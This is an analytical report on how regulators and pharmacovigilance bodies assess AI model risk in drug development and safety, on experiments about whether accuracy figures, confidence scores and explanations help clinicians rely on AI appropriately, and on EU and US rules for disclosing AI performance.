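The guidance contains no numerical pass marks, but a calculation shows how the demand for evidence grows with risk. Suppose the model rates *n* participants as low-risk and none of them has the reaction. The highest true reaction rate *p* still plausible at the 95% level solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 low-risk participants would have the reaction, the company needs about 3,000 of them with no reactions, and few trials of a new drug are that large.

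If nurses phone the participants at home and catch nine in ten reactions in time, the model could be wrong ten times as often for the same harm, and 300 participants would be enough. However, the company would also need evidence that the nurses catch nine in ten. Reducing a model's influence therefore means that some of the evidence must cover the human check instead of the model.

### Still a draft

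The FDA has not finalised the guidance. Its drug centre still described it as a draft in June 2026 on the web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and the FDA had not listed it among the 2026 entries in *Newly Added Guidance Documents* as of 20 October.

The main changes have been in the circumstances around the guidance. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have since left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on the guidance, as saying it is unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so a final version of the guidance may use different terms.

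Companies that use AI on adverse event reports get less help from the framework than those running trials. The FDA encourages early discussion of model risk, but companies generally don't submit their pharmacovigilance procedures to the agency. They keep them on file and provide them on request, for example during an inspection. The FDA's programme for discussing AI in pharmacovigilance doesn't offer advice on complying with the regulations. A company may therefore rate the risk of its own model and get no outside opinion until it is inspected.

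Fakhouri thinks that fear of inspection makes companies read the guidance too conservatively. In *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*, she told Trang (2026) that it was meant to be flexible and that she has urged former colleagues to publish more worked examples. She now advises drug companies at Parexel, a contract research organisation, so she has an interest in lighter demands on them. But a company that has to choose its own pass mark would clearly benefit from examples.

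### Risk ratings in drug safety

The CIOMS report's chapter on taking a risk-based approach also has a figure called "Model risk matrix". *Leap of fAIth* (Bryant, 2026) describes the CIOMS principle as basing the amount of validation, monitoring and documentation for each use on what is at stake. Bryant is a manager at ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software. He observes that many organisations treat a human reviewer as the one safeguard that covers everything else, whereas CIOMS treats review as one control among several.

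The table applies the FDA's two factors to drug safety. The first two ratings are the FDA's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing which Drug A participants go home | High | High | High |
| Checking the fill level of Drug B vials | Low | High | Medium |
| Extracting whether a patient died, with a person checking every entry | Low | High | Medium |
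| Extracting whether a patient died, with no check | High | High | High |

The last two rows can describe identical software with identical accuracy. The consequences of an error also differ between fields on the same form, since a missed death can delay an urgent report and a misspelt street name usually can't. In clinical trials, Fakhouri would similarly concentrate oversight on data such as a marker of cancer progression and apply little to a patient's home address.

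### What one language model test supports

CIOMS describes a proof-of-concept study in which a pharmaceutical company used GPT-4 to extract data from the documents that reach its case-processing staff. Simpler software, which picks out predefined items such as the reporter's country, had not consistently improved this work in practice.

The company built a pipeline around the model. It first converted the documents to a uniform format. A template then listed the fields for GPT-4 to fill in, with hints about where to find the information. For fields with a fixed list of permitted values, the software matched the answers to that list. Staff also received copies of the documents with the extracted terms highlighted.

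For the evaluation, the company calculated a match score for the extracted fields and averaged it over the cases in each category. It also randomly assigned four experienced professionals to work either entirely by hand or with fields that GPT-4 had already filled in, and recorded how long they took on each document.

At most, this design can support using GPT-4 within this pipeline to fill in a fixed set of fields in similar documents for experienced staff to check. Even for that use, the two measures leave many questions unanswered.

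An average match score can hide a failure in the field that matters most. Suppose a form has 20 fields. If the software is 98% accurate on each of 19 fields but correctly records whether the reaction was serious only 38% of the time, its average is still 95%. The share of forms with no mistakes can also be much lower than the average. If each field independently had a 95% chance of being correct, only 36% of forms would have no mistakes.

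The timing comparison has too few people to rule out chance. If two professionals worked each way, there were six possible ways to divide the four, so both people with pre-filled fields would be faster than both people without them one time in six even if the software made no difference. The times also don't measure how many wrong entries the staff accepted.

The study does not support entering the data without checking it, giving the tool to new staff, or having the same model judge whether the drug caused the reaction. CIOMS warns that its use cases may not reflect all of the guidance's principles because they predate it.

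### How organisations leave the evaluated scope without noticing

Software often produces normal-looking output for inputs that nobody tested. If a company tests a language-model extraction tool on English reports and then uses it on Portuguese ones, the tool will probably still fill in every field. Overall accuracy may barely change. If the tool is right 95% of the time in English and 50% in Portuguese, and 3% of reports are Portuguese, the average only falls to 93.7%.

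| Change | Why it is easy to miss | New evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New language | The model still fills in every field | Have fluent speakers label a sample in that language and report the results separately |
| Vaccines in place of medicines | The reporting form may be the same | Test on vaccine reports and choose the threshold again |
| New medical terminology | The software may match a new term to an older one | Update the labels in the test set and add reports that need the new terms |
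| New model version or prompt | The screen looks the same to staff | Rerun the full test before switching, several times if the output varies |
| No human check | The software itself is unchanged | Test the software alone, against a stricter pass mark |

These tests can be small. If the tool fills in a field correctly in 90% of reports, testing it on 200 reports in the new language would measure its accuracy on that field to within about four percentage points. The vaccine row has a precedent in vigiMatch2017, which raised too many false alarms on vaccine reports.

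Past approval can also make a company overconfident. The FDA applies context of use to laboratory and computer methods that replace animal tests. It cautions that a method's inclusion in an earlier review is not general approval of it, according to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). For AI models, the FDA expects companies to repeat parts of the assessment after a change, depending on how much the change affects performance.

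Companies have the strongest incentive to remove the human check, because it costs the most. Bryant argues that a year of reliable data on a field should justify checking only the low-confidence extractions. He adds that regulators haven't yet indicated whether they would accept this.

Suppose the software fills in a field 10,000 times and makes 200 errors, 155 of them among the 1,000 low-confidence entries and 45 among the other 9,000. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If they check every entry, 40 errors remain. If they check only the low-confidence entries, they miss 31 errors and never see the other 45, so 76 remain. Checking only those entries cuts the number of checks by 90% but nearly doubles the remaining errors, which may be acceptable if the field records a street name but not if it records a death.

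The year of data would also make the software look better than it is, because errors the reviewers missed would count as correct. The company's records would show 36 errors among the high-confidence entries instead of 45. To get a fair figure, a second person should fill in the field for a random sample of those entries without seeing the software's answer. A sample of 2,000 would contain about ten errors, few enough to show that the error rate is under 1%.

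### Can a general-purpose model have a narrow scope?

One objection is that nobody can enforce a narrow scope for a general-purpose language model. The model will answer questions about any drug in any language, staff can type whatever they like into a chat window, and its supplier can change it.

In August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, summarised in the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026). The risks it lists include uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use and limited insight into third-party models. The centre also doubts that exhaustive testing of inputs and outputs is practical for these devices.

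For many regulated tasks, however, the company can build the limits into the software around the model. In the GPT-4 case, the template fixes which questions the model answers. The company could add a language detector that sends Portuguese reports to staff. It could also log every model version and prompt, so that an inspector could compare the log with the test report. The detector would need testing too, but that would take much less work than testing GPT-4 in every language.

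A narrow task can also make the output easier to verify than the model. Fakhouri describes a company that wanted to use Claude, a language model, to translate a program into another programming language. Rules from 2002 led the company towards validating Claude itself, which she considers impossible for a tool whose output varies. Instead, the company could run the original and translated programs on the same data and compare the results.

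None of this helps with an open-ended assistant that answers whatever a doctor asks. For such devices, the FDA's device centre is considering competence tests modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. Developers would test clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, among other things, and then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions. Confirming them is essential because, in the study by Bean and colleagues, the models' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using them.

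The centre is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including having clinicians review samples of output. This would work better for common faults than for rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review 500 answers a month, they will see about one dangerous answer every two months.

The device centre's proposed risk ratings, which resemble the drug framework's two factors, depend on how independently the device acts and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A developer that can't list every question an assistant will receive can therefore still limit what the assistant may do, for example by letting it offer information but never order treatment. When a drug company's staff paste case reports into a general chat window, no such limit applies, and the company's test of its extraction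 pipeline doesn't cover the answers they get.

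## Does performance information help people rely on AI appropriately?

The limits stated in a disclosure, such as a rule against pasting case reports into a chat window, work only if staff follow them. CIOMS expects disclosure to change what people do, claiming that metrics, examples and comparisons give "the necessary context to build trust and appropriate reliance on AI systems".

Trust in an AI system is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with the system's output. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct output and reject incorrect output. Clinicians may say they doubt AI advice and then rely on it anyway, according to earlier work cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of professional sleep scorers. A company that surveyed its staff only about trust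 would therefore learn little about how they use the software.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

In most experiments, people answer alone, see the AI's answer and may then change their own. The simplest measure of reliance is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), an evaluation of AI for eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of the decisions that the AI contradicted and experts changed 42.6%. Trainees relied on the AI more, but the switch fraction doesn't measure whether either group's reliance was appropriate.

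To find out whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers have to separate right advice from wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries who each answered 16 questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The reported results imply these counts.

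| Physician's answer before seeing CORA's | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

Reliance matters most in two of these cells. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions it could have corrected, an adoption rate of 64.3%. They kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 decisions in which CORA could have misled them, a resistance rate of 64.6%. A low adoption rate indicates under-reliance, and a low resistance rate indicates over-reliance. A person who always followed CORA would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance.

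*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing such results with the better of two baselines, always following the human or always following the AI. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA. CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians improved a lot but still fell short of the better baseline. If they had always picked the right answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have reached 94%.

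The physicians would have scored better on average if they had always followed CORA, but they would then have accepted all 48 wrong answers that they could have rejected. An organisation that keeps a human check to catch errors should therefore look at the resistance rate as well as the average. Measuring the resistance rate precisely takes a lot of data. The 736 decisions included only 48 relevant cases, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 78%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 2,900 decisions, and more if the software made fewer mistakes.

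### One accuracy figure for the whole system

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance helps people use it, or whom it helps. The largest early experiments tested the narrower question of how a stated accuracy changes people's willingness to follow a model.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 online workers in the United States. Each worker read about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two people would want to meet the other again. After seeing a model's prediction, they could change their own. The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. They had built four models with these accuracies and chosen dates on which all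 four made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came only from what workers were told about accuracy.

Workers who were told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the other workers did. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's prediction when it differed from their own. Halfway through, all workers learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates, and after that the stated accuracy accounted for 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

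Two follow-up experiments varied the model's accuracy in the first half. In the second experiment, with 757 new participants, people treated a model that had been right only 55% of the time about the same afterwards whether the researchers had claimed 60% or 90% accuracy. If the model had been right every time, the claim still affected how people treated it. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected behaviour whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

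People discount an accuracy claim once they see poor results, which is reassuring. But the workers who read a higher figure followed the same predictions more often, including the wrong ones. People can use a system's overall accuracy to judge how much to rely on it in general, but not to identify which of its next 20 outputs is wrong.

Telling people a model's accuracy can raise their trust in it even when the stated accuracy is no better than chance. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged, with a model's help, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They trusted its predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. However, a later experiment on the same kind of task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that guidelines and an accuracy statement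 did not significantly increase trust.

People can also make too little use of an accurate performance figure. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, so many must have rejected good advice. Those who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting answer from the AI. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

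### Do people understand the figures?

Part of the problem may be how people read percentages. Lai and Tan also tried explaining accuracy as a frequency, meaning a count out of a number of cases. With this explanation, stating 50% accuracy had almost the same effect as stating nothing, which is the right response to a model that does no better than chance. This is useful but limited evidence for frequencies. The explanation lowered trust in the model's predictions, which is desirable only if trust was too high. The experiment also tested overall accuracy rather than precision, which is much easier to misread.

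He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested another aid, explaining accuracy by analogy with something familiar. Familiar analogies made the accuracy figure easier to understand but did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or their results with it. Understanding the figure therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for appropriate reliance.

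People may also want a different performance measure from the one they get. Yin and colleagues describe a survey about four hypothetical applications in which users generally gave more weight to recall than to precision when deciding whether a system was good enough, though the weighting varied by application. Readers can't calculate either measure from accuracy alone.

Two sentences would cover the name remover's precision and recall: "Of every 100 words the software masks, about 55 are part of a name. Of every 100 name words in the reports, it leaves about 13 visible." Staff can learn from the first that a masked word may well be clinical information, and from the second that they still have to look for names before sharing a report.

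### Confidence in each answer

A confidence score seems to solve the problem with overall accuracy because it varies from case to case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers randomly varied whether workers saw the model's confidence, saw its prediction, and had a piece of information the model lacked. They stated confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people, and had checked that the scores were accurate.

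Workers who saw the model's confidence scores followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who saw no scores followed it about equally often at every level. Yet seeing the scores did not make the first group's final answers more accurate. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every confidence level. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so their own judgement was a poor substitute.

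This matters for any plan to send low-confidence cases to staff. The plan works if staff can get information the software lacks, for example by opening the original letter or phoning the pharmacist. If they see only the same few fields, a well-calibrated score will help them spot doubtful cases but not find the right answers. In the experiment, extra information made no clear difference, but it gave workers only a small advantage because the model was almost as accurate without it.

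High confidence scores can also do harm. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 healthcare professionals did a breast cancer task with AI support. High scores substantially increased their trust, but also led them to rely on the AI too much and lowered their diagnostic accuracy. CIOMS anticipates part of this problem by asking organisations to validate confidence scores and explain their meaning to end users. The income experiment suggests that even validated and explained scores may not improve decisions.

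Overall accuracy may also influence people more than confidence scores do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% along with confidence scores, then let them see the model be right 55% or 95% of the time. Stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow the model more than its confidence in a particular case did.

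### Descriptions of where the system fails

Another approach is to tell users which kinds of cases the system gets wrong, which the CIOMS items on subsets and examples should reveal. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this approach with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus a warning about the kinds of cases where the AI did badly.

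Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only two of five in one problem group and one of five in another. Participants might be warned that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item. The researchers told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 73% of these items.

| Task | Result with AI and warnings | Where the gain came from |
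| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points better than working alone (95% interval) | Following the AI more on ordinary items |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | People were already right about 90% of the time |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points better than working alone (95% interval) | Ordinary items and one group of woodpeckers |

People who saw warnings were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without them. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on those birds than people with no AI, and adding the warnings eliminated that drop in performance.

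The fake review task shows how hard it is to act on a correct figure. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed its answer on every flagged review and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for always following it. The workers didn't improve significantly on the flagged reviews, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect the workers didn't know what to do after learning that the AI was probably wrong. A warning in drug safety should therefore include an instruction, such as "check the age in the narrative before you reject this pair".

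The more consistent effect was that people relied on the AI more on items without a warning. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that confining the errors to a few known groups made the AI look more reliable elsewhere. That helped in this study because the AI was 95% accurate on the other items. If a developer listed two failure types but missed a third, the list could make staff less careful with the third type, which also needed checking. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between people with and without warnings, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected these changes.

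The researchers advise keeping descriptions short, giving people something to act on, and covering only failures that are common or serious. They warn that people who see messages constantly start to ignore them.

### Why explanations can increase automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. An explanation may not reduce this bias, even though it gives people something to check. It can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people may judge how plausible it sounds instead of checking the answer. CIOMS warns that a plausible explanation for a wrong output may make some users more likely to accept it without proper review.

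For language models, CIOMS suggests that organisations may prefer justifications that link to source documents over the model's own account of its reasoning. CORA's citations are this kind of justification. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
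| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When most of the physicians rating a question judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

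The evidence has three weaknesses. The study had only 48 cases in which a physician's own answer was right and the advice was wrong. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how the physicians would have behaved without them. The physicians also decided for themselves what counted as support, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. The association fits the CIOMS warning, but it doesn't prove that citations caused the switches.

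The physicians more often rejected CORA's right answer and stayed wrong (61 cases) than abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one (17 cases). Which mistake matters more depends on the harm each causes, as with missed names and needlessly masked words.

Explanations do help in some settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% for those whose AI explained its output and 79.1% for those whose AI did not, with a 95% interval for the gain of about 1 to 8 points. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. Perhaps the explanations helped because radiologists could check them against the image.

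Other recent studies found smaller effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate (48.8%, against 49.8% before). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. It counted reliance as appropriate when people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Reliance was appropriate 61.8% of the time with the AI's overall advice alone, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with explanations plus separate advice for each type of input. Always following the AI would have scored 75%.

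The form of an explanation also matters. The sleep-scoring paper describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the individual case were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw typical examples. The radiologists were mostly unaware of this influence, so asking users which explanation they prefer may not identify the one that helps them.

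### What professionals do with wrong advice

The clearest demonstration of automation bias in clinicians used no explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen in advance which ones would be wrong. The first ten were all right, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

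| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, since the comparison isn't with unaided reading. Still, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions also worked as a kind of performance disclosure, because they showed a perfect record that the system did not maintain. A vendor's demonstration on a few easy cases could have the same effect.

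Under-reliance is common too. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed throat disease before and after seeing a model's answer. When the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer in 39.2% of cases where it was right and 30.2% of cases where it was wrong, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They showed only a little ability to tell good advice from bad. Across all 800 assessments, their accuracy rose from about 50% to 57%, while the model alone was right in 67%.

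*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* is an even stronger case. It tested software that detects a type of bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The AI found 81.7% of cases. Three radiologists found 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, so they must have dismissed many correct alarms. Their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, which suggests that they accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Chatbot users in the study by Bean and colleagues also did worse than the chatbot alone, so the pattern isn't confined to doctors.

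### From the laboratory to daily work

Most of the experiments that varied performance information used online workers who had only a few dollars at stake. Professionals know more, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could improve decisions if people's knowledge made up for the model's errors. But the mammogram results show that experience doesn't reliably help people make up for those errors.

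The experiments' error rates also differ from those in daily work. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, and the AI was wrong on 27% of items in the failure-description experiment. Staff may see far fewer errors from a good tool. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how often staff would resist wrong advice, as can happen in tests with too many planted errors, although a lower error rate also means fewer chances to be misled. The review that describes the mammogram study cautions against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

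Feedback may be the most important difference between Yin and colleagues' experiment and drug safety work. They showed all participants the model's score after 20 predictions, which weakened the influence of its stated accuracy. A drug safety assessor who accepts a wrong "not a duplicate" may never find out, so the figure in the original disclosure could shape behaviour for years, even if it was wrong from the start. An employer could provide feedback by having a second person check a random sample each month and showing staff the results. The CIOMS governance grid doesn't include this.

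Studies of routine use often measure users' opinions. For example, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists about a tool they used in their normal work to detect brain bleeds. This setting is more realistic than a laboratory test, but the survey did not measure whether radiologists followed the tool when it was right.

These experiments also tested single pieces of information, such as one accuracy figure or one type of warning, and none of them studied drug safety staff. A company could test a full disclosure itself by randomly giving half its assessors the usual one-line accuracy claim and the other half a page with frequencies, known failures and what to do about them. Both groups would process the same reports, including some whose right answers the company already knows. Comparing the groups' adoption and resistance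 rates would show whether the page changed decisions, and adding a short questionnaire would show whether it changed trust without changing decisions.

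## What does the law require developers to disclose, and to whom?

No law requires a drug company to test its disclosures on its own assessors. Legal duties mostly concern who receives the evaluation results. Regulators may see confidential files, including test data and unfavourable results. Organisations that deploy a system receive instructions and any other information their contracts entitle them to. The public receives summaries at most.

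The rules are also unsettled. During 2026 the EU postponed its main disclosure duties, and the United States repealed one that had applied for less than two years.

| Instrument | Who discloses to whom | Status | Consequence of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer to deploying organisations and, on request, to authorities | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
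| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Manufacturer to the FDA, users and the public | Draft since January 2025 | None for ignoring the guidance itself |
| US certification rule for health record software | Software developer to hospitals and clinicians | Applied from January 2025; repeal takes effect from 28 December 2026 | Loss of certification |
| EU manufacturing rules, Annex 22 on AI | Drug manufacturer to inspectors | Draft published in July 2025 | Would work through manufacturing licences |
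| EMA–FDA joint principles | Drug companies to regulators, users and patients | Published in January 2026, not binding | None |
| General pharmacovigilance law | Company holding the medicine's licence to inspectors | In force, not specific to AI | Fines or loss of the licence |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that already needs outside approval under EU law, as many AI medical devices do, or because its use appears on a list that includes credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency calls. A 2026 postponement moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.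 A hospital that buys diagnostic software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without a right to the information described below.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to supply instructions for use. These must state the accuracy the developer measured and users can expect, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people and describe the test data. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, requires a particular metric or makes an exception for trade secrets.

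This leaves room for the misleading figures described earlier. Suppose the hypothetical duplicate rule, which is 93% accurate but finds only 40% of duplicates, counted as high-risk. Its developer could report 93% accuracy in the instructions. Annex IV requires the developer to explain in a confidential technical file why the chosen metrics suit the system. That explanation would be hard to write for this rule, but the buyer would never see it.

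The technical file must also describe the test data and include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. The developer prepares the file before selling the system and keeps it for ten years. Authorities can ask for the file and the training and test data. They can demand source code only when other checks have proved insufficient.

Even for the file, Annex IV doesn't explicitly require several items on the CIOMS list: the prevalence in the test set, the agreement between labellers, a comparison with the current method, and examples of errors. A strict authority could argue that some of these are necessary to describe the test properly, and a developer could argue that they aren't.

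Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that deploy a high-risk system to use it according to its instructions. If the instructions require a doctor to check every result, a hospital that drops the check breaks the law. Ignoring the limits in a voluntary disclosure may be unwise without being illegal.

A developer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, these maximums are €60 million and €20 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

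Public access depends on why a system is classed as high-risk. For most listed uses, developers must enter the system and its instructions for use in a public EU database, so anyone will be able to read the declared accuracy. The database doesn't cover medical devices. EU device law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

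Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to give companies that build on them documentation on matters such as accepted inputs and training data. The required documentation doesn't include test results. Developers of the most powerful models must give detailed evaluation results to the European Commission's AI Office if it asks.

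### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has not finalised its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the source of the example model card. The agency's agenda for fiscal 2026 put the guidance on the "B-list" of documents it would publish if it had the resources. Finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A final version may therefore appear by September 2027, though the new priority list includes one document held over from the previous year.

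A final version wouldn't bind anyone either. The FDA explains in the draft that "should" means something is recommended, and manufacturers may choose another approach that satisfies the law. The law imposes a more general duty. Before selling most higher-risk devices, a manufacturer must give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The guidance describes the evidence the agency would like to see for AI, including the data, the development process, the validation study and the plan for monitoring performance. A manufacturer that leaves something out doesn't break a disclosure law, but it may face questions and delay. The FDA can also act against a device whose labelling is false or misleading, for example by seeking a court order to seize it.

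Most of the evidence stays in the FDA's confidential file. Users receive the labelling, and the public receives the device summary.

Some software that advises clinicians avoids FDA review partly by showing them the basis for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software is not a device if it meets four conditions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement instead of giving orders. It must also let the clinician review the basis of each recommendation, which includes a plain-language account of its methods, validation and limitations.

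In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the last condition. A summary of the general approach is now enough if it lets the intended clinician understand the basis of the recommendation, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026). Disclosure to clinicians thus replaces FDA review, and nobody at the agency routinely checks whether the stated validation is accurate. This assumes that clinicians can judge advice from such a summary. The mammogram experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions.

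The FDA (2026) issued its discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August. The law firm Katten notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect. Draft guidance is on the priority list for fiscal 2027.

### The repealed rule for health record software

Hospitals also use predictive tools inside their electronic health records, for example to estimate which patients will deteriorate. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. These covered the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, training data, validity and fairness in test data, and validity in data from elsewhere. For some items, including external validation, the software could state that no information was available, so doctors could at least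 see that they had no evidence of how the tool performed elsewhere.

Certification is voluntary in principle, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so most developers had a strong incentive to follow the rule and stay certified.

The federal health IT office, known as ONC, proposed removing these requirements in December 2025. The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, whose members would receive the information, asked ONC to keep the requirements unchanged.

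ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from 34 in the proposal. But Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that it removes every source attribute requirement, for both simple rule-based tools and predictive ones. The rule also removes developers' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

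The change also ends documentation and annual review duties, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The government expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, but this figure includes savings from changes unrelated to AI. It doesn't measure what the model cards cost or what hospitals lose without them.

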